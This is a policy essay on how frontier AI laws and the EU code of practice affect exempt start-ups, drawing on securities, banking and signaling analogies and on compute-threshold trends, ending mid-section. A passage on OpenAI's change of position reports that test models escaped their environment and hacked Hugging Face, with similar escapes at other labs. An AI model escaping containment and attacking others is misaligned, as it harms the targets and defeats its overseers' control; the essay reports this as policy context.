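The EU publishes a list of companies that volunteered to follow its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) later listed 21, plus xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter. The list includes Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also much smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, LINAGORA and Pleias. Most of these smaller developers probably have no model above the EU's systemic-risk threshold, though the list gives no compute figures.

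The AI Act already binds these companies to much of what they signed, so their signatures are weaker evidence of anticipatory compliance than they appear. The code's transparency and copyright chapters help companies meet duties that apply to all providers of general-purpose models. Only the safety and security chapter contains the duties reserved for the most advanced models. According to the European Commission, a company that has no such model and no plan to build one may still sign this chapter and name the models to which it will apply. The list does not show which of the small signatories did this, so it can't be used to count the exempt developers that took on the duties meant for the largest ones.

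Signing the code has a practical advantage for duties that already apply, because the Commission focuses on whether signatories keep to the code. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it obeys the Act, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's, and may receive more requests for information. A small developer without a legal department might well prefer to sign, especially since it can withdraw its signature at any time.

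Two of the smaller signatories have explained why they signed. In *A Signature and a Stance*, the German company Aleph Alpha welcomes the legal certainty and describes transparency as a way to build trust with customers and partners. It says it already published model documentation and made its code available. Domyn (2025), an Italian developer, points to its work in finance, government and advanced manufacturing, where clients need suppliers they can trust to obey the law. It too says the principles of the code it signed were already part of how it works.

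Both statements support the idea that customers matter, but neither company says that a client demanded a signature. The statements are also meant to make the companies look good. If the companies already followed these practices, signing added little burden.

Domyn also explains how the code makes the safety chapter lighter for small and medium-sized companies. They may put less detail in their model reports, appoint one person instead of a committee to oversee risk, and ask the European AI Office for help. These concessions lower the cost of following the chapter, both for small companies that do so voluntarily and for those that cross the compute threshold.

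An earlier version of the European Commission list had 28 names. The later list drops eight of them, including Lawise, Accexible and Cyber Institute, and adds one, AI Studio Delta. The Commission gives no reason for the removals. The companies may have found the code too much work, gone out of business or turned out not to be model providers, so the change is poor evidence of how burdensome compliance is.

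### Exempt companies and the Sarbanes-Oxley audit

There is better data from American securities law, because companies must state publicly whether an auditor has examined their financial controls. Until Congress permanently exempted small companies in 2010, those companies had reason to expect that the SEC would stop delaying the audit requirement for them.

GAO's *Auditor Attestation on Internal Controls* (2013) counted the exempt companies that got the audit anyway. There were 80 in 2005, or 1.3% of the total. The number rose to 256 in 2008 and peaked in 2009 at 435 out of 6,285, or 6.9%. GAO thinks some of these companies were preparing for the coming deadline. The number fell after the exemption became permanent, to 299 in 2011.

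The fall of almost a third suggests that some companies had the audit because they thought they might be covered, while most of the rest had other reasons. But even in the peak year, 93% of exempt companies did not have the audit. Some may have learned from the repeated delays not to take the next deadline seriously, which would lower p in the decision rule.

Cost probably explains much of the reluctance. GAO estimated from a survey that companies worth less than $10 billion paid an average of about $350,000 for this part of the audit in 2012, or 29% of their total audit fees. The companies that volunteered may also have been better able to afford it. In 2011 their total audit fees averaged 1.2% of revenue, compared with 3.4% at exempt companies that did not volunteer, even though the volunteers bought more auditing. This is probably because they had more revenue, though the academics GAO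 asked could not say for certain.

The exemption also gives investors less assurance. GAO's 2025 report cites several studies suggesting that newly listed companies with reduced disclosure duties pay more for capital. Representatives of two credit rating agencies told GAO that a voluntary audit would raise their confidence in a company's accounts, while a third said it might not affect the rating. Despite this investor pressure, few small companies paid for an audit.

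### Which exemptions new public companies use

The JOBS Act of 2012 let newly public "emerging growth companies," originally those with less than $1 billion in yearly revenue, choose among several exemptions. *The JOBS Act, Two Years Later*, a report by the law firm Latham & Watkins, shows which exemptions these companies used when they went public.

| Choice | First year | Second year |
| --- | --- | --- |
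| Planned to delay the audit of financial controls, or reserved the right to | 97% | 98% |
| Disclosed less about executives' pay | 75% | 85% |
| Published two years of audited accounts instead of three | 50% | 65% |
| Gave up the extra time to adopt new accounting standards | 80% | 77% |

Almost every company kept the option of avoiding the expensive audit, but most gave up the extra time to comply with new accounting standards. This was probably because nobody knew how much delaying future standards would save, and because investors find it harder to compare companies that use different ones. Use of the pay and accounts exemptions grew in the second year, so investors can't have punished the first users very severely.

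Other surveys found the same pattern. *Companies Not Taking Advantage of JOBS Act IPO Perks* (Accounting Today, 2014) reports a study by the law firm Paul Hastings, which found that fewer than 5% of companies used every exemption and 86% gave up the extra time. The accounting firm EY found, in figures published in CFO, a magazine for finance executives, that 96% disclosed less about pay and 69% published only two years of accounts. The same article warned companies going public against looking less transparent than their peers.

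The law firm Gibson Dunn looked at three companies that had kept the extra time, and two of them had warned investors that relying on the exemptions might make it harder to raise capital. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence that any investor refused to invest.

An exempt company probably also has more reason to follow the rules when few others are exempt. Emerging growth companies made up 90% of initial public offerings in 2024, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *2025 IPO Report*, so an investor who avoided them would have had little left to buy. The proportions may be reversed among frontier AI developers, since the best-known ones are covered and publish frameworks. An exempt developer that published nothing would stand out more.

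The securities evidence suggests that exempt AI developers will be more likely to take on some duties voluntarily than others. Many may publish a framework, which, like the common accounting standards, is fairly cheap and lets outsiders compare companies. A yearly outside audit is closer to the Sarbanes-Oxley audit, which nearly all exempt companies declined to buy. Start-ups are therefore least likely to volunteer for the heavier duties that would hurt them most.

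### Suppliers to companies that must report

This prediction can fail if the law gives customers a reason to make demands of exempt suppliers. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 required large companies to report on their suppliers as well as themselves, so they sent questionnaires to small suppliers that the directive did not cover. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a limit on what they could ask. Requests to suppliers with up to 1,000 employees would generally have to stay within a simpler voluntary standard. The pressure on suppliers was evidently strong enough to prompt the proposal, although the proposal does not state what the questionnaires cost each supplier.

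The frontier AI laws lack the feature that caused the problem, because a covered developer has to report only on its own models, not on the exempt companies that supply it or buy from it. A start-up that sells training data to a large lab may have to sign a security agreement, but the state laws don't require the lab to collect a safety framework from it. If a later law required covered developers, or the banks and hospitals that use AI, to vouch for their suppliers, duties could spread to exempt developers much faster. The EU's proposed limit on questionnaires would then be a useful template.

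### Copying what covered developers publish

Supporters of size limits can also reply that complying early takes little work. The first developer to write a safety framework has to decide which dangers to test for, who can stop a release and what to do after an incident, but later developers can read its answers online. Tran (2025) points out in *Governing Frontier AI* that California's publication duty also binds laboratories that had not followed the best voluntary practice. More examples should therefore become available.

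Regulators also publish help. The transparency chapter of the European code comes with a form for documenting a model. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains the safety chapter's commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. A company must assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the system works. The report gives a detailed checklist for assigning these roles, which an exempt developer could follow without hiring a consultant.

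A start-up that copies a covered developer's commitments saves more effort on writing them than on carrying them out. Such a commitment can require a company to give the people responsible for it enough staff, money, information and computing power. Covered developers may also redact trade secrets, which could include the test methods a start-up most needs. A start-up that copies a promise to test every model and then doesn't might be worse off than one that promised nothing, because a customer could accuse it of deception.

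Suppose copying reduces the cost of preparing from $300,000 to $50,000. If being unprepared still costs an extra $1 million, the funded lab should start early once its chance of being covered reaches 6%, down from 36%. But the examples will still be online in two years, so copying also makes waiting cheaper. If the extra cost of being unprepared falls to $200,000, the threshold is 30%, close to the original 36%. Copying may therefore not persuade many more firms to start early. It mainly helps firms like the fine-tuner, which would pay a sixth as much to satisfy the client that insists on a framework.

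The reply is much weaker for audits, since another company's report is no substitute for one's own.

### Costs that come from other AI laws

Critics who say that frontier laws burden start-ups often cite the costs of laws that have no comparable size limit. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) discuss New York's RAISE Act together with California's AB 1018, a bill on unequal treatment by automated systems, and Colorado's SB 205, a law against algorithmic discrimination. They argue that safety protocols, impact assessments and audits are onerous for companies without a general counsel. That objection is reasonable for a law that covers such companies. But they wrote in September 2025, before New York adopted the revenue test that now exempts these small companies from the RAISE Act's main duties.

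Perault and Ramaswamy also cite a study of the GDPR, which found that profits fell by 12% at small companies and by less than 5% at large ones. Like the other GDPR results, this is evidence for having an exemption, but it doesn't show whether exempt firms comply anyway.

*America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (Richardson and Tanenblatt, 2026), an opinion article in Fortune, describes PerceptIn, a start-up that worked on self-driving vehicles. PerceptIn budgeted $10,000 for compliance but paid more than $344,000 for each deployment project, over twice its research and development costs. The company has since gone out of business. The article also cites an estimate that California's privacy and cybersecurity rules cost a small business nearly $16,000 a year, and an analysis in which tripling a start-up's fixed compliance costs turns a 13% profit margin into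 a 7% loss.

None of these costs comes from a law on frontier models. PerceptIn closed in late 2025, before California's SB 53 took effect, and its business was deploying vehicles, not training giant models. Richardson and Tanenblatt's other examples concern hiring software, which several jurisdictions regulate because it is used to make decisions about people.

The two kinds of cost are easy to confuse within a single company. A start-up that sells hiring software may write an impact assessment because a state anti-discrimination law requires one, then show it to investors who ask about AI safety. An outside observer could mistake this for anticipatory compliance with a frontier law. Raising the revenue threshold in SB 53 would not reduce the start-up's cost, because the other law would still require the assessment.

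## Whether being covered brings an advantage that companies seek

An exempt developer can follow the rules voluntarily, but it won't appear on the official lists of covered developers that New York and Illinois plan to publish. Critics worry that customers will treat a listing as a recommendation. If they do, large developers might want to be covered despite the burden.

### When a mark tells buyers anything

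Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how a mark can inform people who can't observe quality directly. In Spence's simplest example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2, and an employer can't tell them apart. Education doesn't make anyone more productive. But an amount y of it costs the weaker workers y and the stronger ones only y/2, because they find studying easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. Weaker workers don't bother if 2 − y* < 1, and stronger workers study if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when

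1 < y* < 2

At y* = 1.5, the diploma would raise either worker's earnings by 1, but studying for it would cost a weaker worker 1.5 and a stronger worker 0.75. Only the stronger workers would therefore get it, so it identifies them even though it taught them nothing useful. If studying cost everyone the same, both groups would get the diploma or neither would, and it would carry no information.

A safety mark can help customers identify careful developers if only careful developers would profit from earning it. Suppose the mark would bring a developer an extra $500,000 in profit, before the cost of passing. Passing costs a careful developer $200,000, but it costs a careless one $1 million because it has to build tests it never had. Only the careful developer applies, so customers can use the mark to tell the two apart. If passing only required a form that cost either developer $200,000 to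 complete, both would apply and the mark would no longer distinguish them.

A size test doesn't separate careful developers from careless ones. A developer with $600 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations qualifies either way, and a careless one may qualify sooner because it spends less time on testing. Spence distinguished signals, which people choose to acquire, from indices, such as sex, which they can't change. Revenue and compute fall in between, because companies choose to increase them, but not in order to show customers that they are careful.

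The label may still be some evidence of capability, since a company with a poor model would struggle to sell $500 million of services. But customers hardly need a state list to learn that OpenAI is a leading developer. The list would also include the retailer from the earlier example, which trained one large model to run a shopping assistant.

Customers could learn more from the duties that come with the label. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 forbids a large frontier developer to make materially false statements about whether it follows its own safety framework. It therefore has a little more to lose by breaking its promises than an exempt developer does. An exempt developer could close that gap by making the same promise in its contracts and agreeing to pay damages if it breaks it.

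Coverage could even put customers off, because it identifies a company as a possible source of disasters that kill more than 50 people. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the California bill that preceded SB 53, he warned that rules aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. If people wrongly assumed that smaller models were safer, exempt developers would benefit.

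### Banks that regulators named as too important to fail

Financial regulators have labeled large companies for decades. In September 1984 the US Comptroller of the Currency told Congress that some banks were too big to fail and that the government would protect all their depositors. O'Hara and Shaw (1990), in *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects*, found that shares in the banks believed to be protected rose and shares in other banks fell. Investors reacted to the *Wall Street Journal*'s description of the policy, which differed slightly from what the Comptroller intended.

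Being named was clearly valuable because lenders expected named banks to be rescued. Someone who lends to a protected bank will probably be repaid even if its managers are reckless, so the label is weak evidence of how well they run it.

The advantage shrank once the label brought heavier duties. In *Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014), GAO used 42 statistical models to compare what large and small American banking groups paid to borrow in the bond market. In all 42 models, the larger groups paid less in 2008 and 2009. In more than half, they paid more from 2011 to 2013, after allowing for credit risk. GAO measured the effect of size, not of an official label, and the end of the financial crisis accounts for some of the change.

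*The perennial challenge to counter Too-Big-to-Fail in banking* (Moenninghoff, Ongena and Wieandt, 2015) came closer to separating the effect of being officially designated from the effect of the duties that follow. International regulators had published a list of globally important banks in 2011 and announced stricter rules for them. The study tracked the share prices of the 300 largest banks through 12 such announcements. The new rules reduced the value of the banks they covered, but the designation itself raised it, offsetting part of the loss.

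Cetorelli and Traina (2018), in *Resolving "Too Big to Fail"*, studied one of these duties, the requirement that large banks plan for their own orderly collapse. They estimated that it raised a bank's yearly cost of capital by 0.22 percentage points, or about 10% of its total funding costs. They interpreted the increase as a sign that investors expected less government help.

None of the state AI laws offers covered developers a government rescue, so these developers lack the main source of the banks' advantage. Investors could later come to expect a rescue if the government depended heavily enough on one developer. But that expectation would come from the developer's importance, and repealing SB 53 would not remove it.

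### MetLife and ByteDance

In December 2014 a council of US financial regulators designated MetLife, a large insurer, as systemically important. This brought supervision by the Federal Reserve and the prospect of stricter capital rules. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge overturned the designation, partly because the council had not considered what it would cost the company. MetLife's shares rose by about 5% that day. Investors evidently thought the burden of the designation outweighed its value as an official sign of strength, even though such a sign should have been worth a lot to MetLife, since people who buy life insurance want the insurer to exist decades later.

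Unlike MetLife, the insurer AIG said it welcomed its designation in 2013. The government had rescued AIG in 2008, so AIG had more need than MetLife to show that regulators were watching it closely. The difference between the two insurers suggests that supervision helps a company most when people already doubt its soundness.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, fought its designation as a gatekeeper under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which imposes special duties on large online platforms. A company is presumed to be a gatekeeper if, among other tests, it is worth at least €75 billion and runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. After the European Commission designated it in September 2023, ByteDance argued that most of its value came from its business in China, and that in Europe it was a challenger to companies such as Meta. The EU's General Court rejected the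 case in July 2024, finding that TikTok had quickly grown to about half the size of Facebook or Instagram.

ByteDance did not think any commercial benefit of being named alongside Google and Apple was worth the duties. Its case also shows a weakness of size tests, because a challenger with a rich parent company can meet them just as an incumbent can.

MetLife and ByteDance were trying to escape much heavier duties than the state AI laws impose. Capital rules can tie up billions of dollars, and a gatekeeper can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. These cases therefore show that the label wasn't worth such heavy duties to either company. It could still be worth more than the cost of publishing a safety framework. Better evidence would come from exempt developers asking for coverage, and the small companies that signed the EU's code of practice are the nearest example so far.

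### Who backed the AI laws and who opposed them

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute says that AI incumbents often write the rules that govern them. The history of the state laws supports only part of this. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, and most of the big developers did not publicly support it before it passed. But the companies did supply much of its content. According to the office of Sen. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, SB 53 turned the developers' voluntary commitments into law.

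| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act (signed 2025, amended 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it before it passed | Worried about fines on smaller companies, then welcomed the law |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Lobbied against new burdens in 2025, supported the law later and asked for a stronger one in August 2026 | Supported it by June 2026 |
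| Meta | Opposed | Called the signed law a positive step | Belonged to a trade group that asked for a veto |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) | Opposed | Opposed unless amended | Asked for a veto |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Said it risked entrenching the largest companies | Opposed |

SB 1047 was by far the most demanding of the three bills. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required an outside auditor. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, or 30% for a repeat offense. For a training run that used $100 million of computing, that is $10 million or $30 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. So developers opposed SB 53 less than SB 1047 partly because it demanded less of them.

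KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to back SB 53. The Assembly committee's register of positions, dated three days later, lists Anthropic as a supporter and does not list OpenAI, Google or Meta on either side. Other supporters included Elicit, a small company that sells an AI research assistant and had little reason to fear the bill's main duties.

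Companies that stayed off the register could still rely on their trade groups. CCIA, which represents large technology companies including Google and Meta, joined a coalition letter against SB 53 and asked New York's governor to veto the RAISE Act. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by two CCIA policy managers, repeats the coalition's objection to SB 53's exemption for small developers and extends it to the RAISE Act. It also objects to making developers responsible for what third parties do with a model.

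Legislators had already weakened SB 53 to meet its opponents' concerns. Among other changes, they cut the maximum fine from $10 million and dropped the audits. They also required some kinds of incident to be reported only if they cause actual harm, a change that became important within a year.

### OpenAI's change of position

김 (2026) recounts OpenAI's earlier stance on state AI regulation in *주별 AI 규제 반대하던 오픈AI "캘리포니아 AI 규제법 강화"⋯입장 바꾼 이유는?*, an article for the South Korean outlet iNews24. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom that California should not pass AI rules that could drive start-ups out of the state. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also gave a large sum to Leading the Future, a political fundraising group that wants one set of federal rules instead of many state ones.

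In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident did not trigger any disclosure duty in California and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. Legislators had removed a broader definition of an incident from the bill, and that definition might have covered the hack. Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes days later.

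On August 21 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor them for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity protection throughout a model's development.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on September 9, Lehane (2026) calls for mandatory national safety rules for a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and says the rules should not apply to start-ups, small developers or researchers far from the frontier. The post lists SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported," which is true of 2026 but leaves out the company's lobbying in the summer of 2025. Lehane acknowledges that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of the California bills it now backs, and attributes the change to the recent jump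 in AI capabilities.

### Four reasons an incumbent might support the rules

The first explanation is that companies want a moat. Anthropic's defense of SB 53's exemption for small developers is evidence against a moat aimed at small firms, as is OpenAI's later request that Congress spare them too. The objection to exempting small developers came from CCIA and its allies, whose largest members would have gained if entrants had to bear the same costs. But CCIA also tried to stop both laws, so it was probably looking for arguments against them rather than a way to burden start-ups.

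A narrower moat is possible among the covered developers. Anthropic (2025) argued in its endorsement of SB 53 that without the law, developers of increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety programs to compete. A law that makes a careless large developer spend as much on safety as a careful one raises the careless developer's costs, as in Salop and Scheffman's model. Such a law helps Anthropic against other large developers without affecting start-ups below the compute threshold, but someone who cared only about safety would also want it.

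The second explanation is that the rules match what the company already does. Anthropic already followed most of what SB 53 required, and it named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar practices. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) also praised the law for leaving developers free to choose how they carry out their safety measures. OpenAI's proposal fits this too. By the time Lehane wrote in September, the company had expanded its monitoring of models during training and evaluation, so a legal duty to do so would have required little extra work.

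This explanation accounts for most of the evidence, but not for OpenAI's support of outside audits. Lehane says OpenAI backed the Illinois law, which requires a yearly audit, and supported independent audits in a Massachusetts bill. An audit is a new expense even for a company that behaves well, and it gives outsiders access to internal documents.

The third explanation is that a company accepts a moderate law to avoid stricter laws or a patchwork of different ones. In its policy agenda of June 3, OpenAI (2026) supported the California, New York and Illinois laws as a way to create common standards and reduce fragmentation. It wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks once Congress has passed a comprehensive framework. Anthropic also said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but it endorsed SB 53 because it didn't want to wait for Congress.

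The fourth is sincere concern. Anthropic backed SB 53 while the main trade groups were fighting it, and asked for more than the bill contained, including more detail about developers' tests. It also warned that the compute threshold might miss some powerful models. OpenAI's request came a month after its models had hacked another company, so it had both a reason to worry and a damaged reputation to repair. AIG was in a similar position when it welcomed federal supervision. Lehane's endorsement of four more California bills is weaker evidence, because the legislature had already passed them all and Newsom signed one of them the same day.

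These motives can coexist, and public statements will not separate them. Companies' behavior in later disputes could:

- A company seeking a moat would press lawmakers to cover smaller developers even where there was no new evidence that their models were dangerous.
- A company that likes rules because they match its own practice would resist a duty that required something it did not already do.
- A company mainly worried about scattered rules would lose interest in strict standards once federal law had overridden the states, or would accept a weak federal law in exchange for overriding them.
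- A sincerely worried company would support a costly new duty that applied to itself, spared small firms and left the states free to go further.

OpenAI's support for audits comes closest to the last of these, although the company also wants federal law to eventually override state laws. If a state proposed letting regulators delay the release of dangerous models while exempting small developers, the companies' reactions would reveal more than their support for publishing duties has.

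A company's motive for supporting a rule doesn't determine whether the rule harms its rivals, so the rule's effect matters more to the question of moats. The companies' positions count against the simplest form of the critics' argument, that incumbents ask for regulation to burden start-ups. The evidence is more ambiguous among covered developers.

### What it cost Anthropic to be at the frontier

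A reputation for having the most capable models can also lead to government restrictions. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. The announcement led to a presidential order on June 2 that promised a voluntary arrangement for such models and said it created no licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic's two most advanced models.

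The controls concerned foreign users, but MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, reports that Anthropic complied by disabling the models for all customers. On June 27 the government let a limited group use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after 19 days. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

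Suppose a developer has $10 billion in yearly revenue and earns half of it from the models it has to withdraw. In 19 days it would lose about $260 million in sales, which is 52 times the $5 million a year assumed earlier for the duties in the state laws. It may also permanently lose customers who switch to a competitor.

Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) warned that the controls on Anthropic might set a precedent for OpenAI, Google and Meta. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis by a Democratic-leaning think tank, describes how OpenAI then limited its release of GPT-5.6 on June 26 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad release about twelve days later. The R Street Institute, which favors free markets, gives a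 similar account, calling the Anthropic directive the mandatory preclearance that the June order had ruled out.

The government intervened here because of what the models could do, regardless of the thresholds in the state laws, so an exempt start-up with an equally capable model could face the same treatment. Anthropic had older models to sell in the meantime, but a start-up with one product would have had nothing to sell.

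An informal approval system could therefore become a stronger moat than any of the state laws. A company whose executives already talk to federal officials can learn what those officials want and plan for it. Companies without that access can't, because the government has not published the framework it finished in August. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covers.

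But being established did not protect Anthropic, which was worth more than $900 billion at the time. It had been fighting the Pentagon since February over limits on the military use of its models, and the administration had called it a risk to the government's supply chain. The controls may have been prompted as much by that dispute as by the models' abilities, and a developer on better terms with the government might have been affected much less. Even so, the episode gives incumbents a reason to prefer a published law with known duties, which would fit the third explanation better than the first.

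### Whether exempt developers can earn a comparable mark

California's SB 813, which Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, may give exempt developers another way to show that they are careful. The law requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations," auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, says the system is voluntary and the law takes effect on January 1.

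The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains no size test, so a developer with $20 million in revenue can hire a designated auditor on the same terms as OpenAI. Hiring one is voluntary. The auditor may charge market rates, but its fee can't depend on its findings, and the company being assessed can't control the auditor. The agency must set up procedures to suspend or remove auditors for conflicts of interest, false statements or poor work.

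This comes much closer than a size label to meeting Spence's condition. If auditors examine a system seriously, a careless developer will have to spend more than a careful one to get a good report. The law does not guarantee this, because it sets no standard that a model must pass and does not require anyone to publish an assessment's results. A developer could keep a bad report to itself, and customers would not know whether the developer had failed or never applied. A developer might also look for the most lenient auditor on the list.

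Under SB 813, the state approves auditors, not AI models, and the bill states twice that nothing in it amounts to a state endorsement of any AI system. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that follows the identified standards would be relevant but not conclusive, so an exempt developer gets some legal benefit from paying for one.

The price of an assessment may still keep small developers from getting one. Suppose a good report raises a developer's yearly profit by 0.5% of its revenue. The fine-tuner from the earlier examples, with $20 million in revenue, would gain $100,000. If an assessment costs $300,000, the fine-tuner will decline it, even if it is very careful. A careless developer with $10 billion in revenue would gain $50 million, so it would spend $5 million on the assessment and the fixes needed to pass. Customers would be right to trust the large developer's report, because it fixed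 its problems, but wrong to conclude that the fine-tuner is careless because it has no report.

Simpler assessments for simpler systems would help. The fine-tuner would apply if the price were $50,000. SB 813 lets the agency consult start-ups, among other groups, but leaves it to decide which consultations are appropriate, so start-ups may not get a chance to ask for simpler assessments. The agency's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies, and large companies can spare engineers more easily.

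Large developers may also have an advantage in getting the Californian mark, because SB 813 directs the agency to avoid duplicate work where practicable by accepting audits that companies have commissioned to meet similar requirements. From January 2028, the Illinois law will require covered developers to buy a yearly audit, and California must finish its criteria by that same month. If the agency accepts those audits, covered developers could get the mark for almost no extra money, while an exempt developer would have to pay the full price.

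## How a fixed compute number covers different firms over time

The state laws set a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the EU sets one of 10²⁵. These numbers stay fixed until lawmakers amend them, but the firms above them change. Threshold drift is a change over time in the set of firms a threshold covers. Lawmakers can cause it by changing the number, and technology can cause it while the number stays the same.

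A fixed compute threshold covers more firms as chips get cheaper and training budgets grow. But better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so capable models fall below the threshold. Critics who expect the small-firm exemption to cover fewer firms over time have the first effect in mind. The second worries people who care mainly about safety, though it also helps small firms stay exempt.

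### What a run at each threshold costs

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. The cost of a training run of C operations is

cost = C / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) × $2

By this formula, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, while a run of 10²⁵ costs about $14 million. Epoch AI estimates from benchmark scores that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost about $50 million by the same formula. This roughly matches the statement by Anthropic's chief executive that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

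Those assumptions fit the chips of 2023 and early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That halves the cost to about $70 million for a run of 10²⁶ operations and $7 million for one of 10²⁵. If performance per dollar had instead improved for three full years at Epoch's average rate of 49% a year, the larger run would cost $42 million. But these figures are based on the price of buying chips, and rental prices may have fallen less because demand still exceeds supply. The examples below use $70 million and $7 million.

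Appenzeller and Perault estimated that the final training run is a tenth of some models' development cost. At that ratio, a company that trains a model with 10²⁶ operations may spend $700 million developing it.

### How quickly firms and abilities cross the line

If a firm's largest run grows by a factor g each year, it grows tenfold in

T = ln 10 / ln g

years. A firm that triples its largest run every year therefore goes from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ in about 2.1 years. The same formula works in reverse for algorithms. If the compute needed for some ability falls threefold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in 2.1 years.

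The leading developers have grown faster than that. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. At fivefold growth, compute increases tenfold in 17 months.

Higher spending accounts for about three quarters of this growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. Epoch estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold, which together increase training compute 5.2-fold. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, though much of that money pays for serving users.

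Growth in training compute may soon slow. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. If the trend continued, developers would reach that limit around 2027. If nothing replaced this source of growth, annual growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, and a tenfold increase would take 22 months.

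Estimates of algorithmic progress are much less certain. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives an older figure, in which algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, or grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given ability would fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations in two and a half years.

Recent models suggest the movement may now be faster. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability score and lists it beside its compute estimates:

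| Model | Released | Estimated compute | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 149.7 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out eight and a half months after GPT-5 and roughly matched it with about a seventh of the compute. A threefold yearly improvement would have cut the compute needed by only a little more than half in that time. But the compute estimates are too uncertain to calculate a rate from this pair. Epoch AI says its "likely" estimates, such as those for the three Chinese models, are accurate within a factor of ten, and its "speculative" ones, such as those for Grok 4 and GPT-5, within a factor of thirty. Distillation may also explain part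 of the gap.

The table better supports the simpler claim that models close to the mid-2025 frontier now fall below even the EU's threshold. Epoch's estimates put three models from two companies below it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is only 3% below, so it could well be above the threshold, but the other two are further below. None of the three was at the frontier when it was released. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 161.

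Closed models don't keep their lead for long either. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model for hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

Caputo (January 2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expected fixed compute numbers to fit worse for a related reason. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Caputo argued that if larger pretraining runs stopped being the main source of progress, many more companies could build frontier models, and regulators could no longer rely on knowing which few to watch. At the time, leading developers were reportedly disappointed with their largest runs. Epoch's trend still shows fivefold growth in late 2026, which is evidence against the prediction that scaling would stall, although the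 largest run Epoch has estimated is still Grok 4.

### Forecasts of how many models will cross

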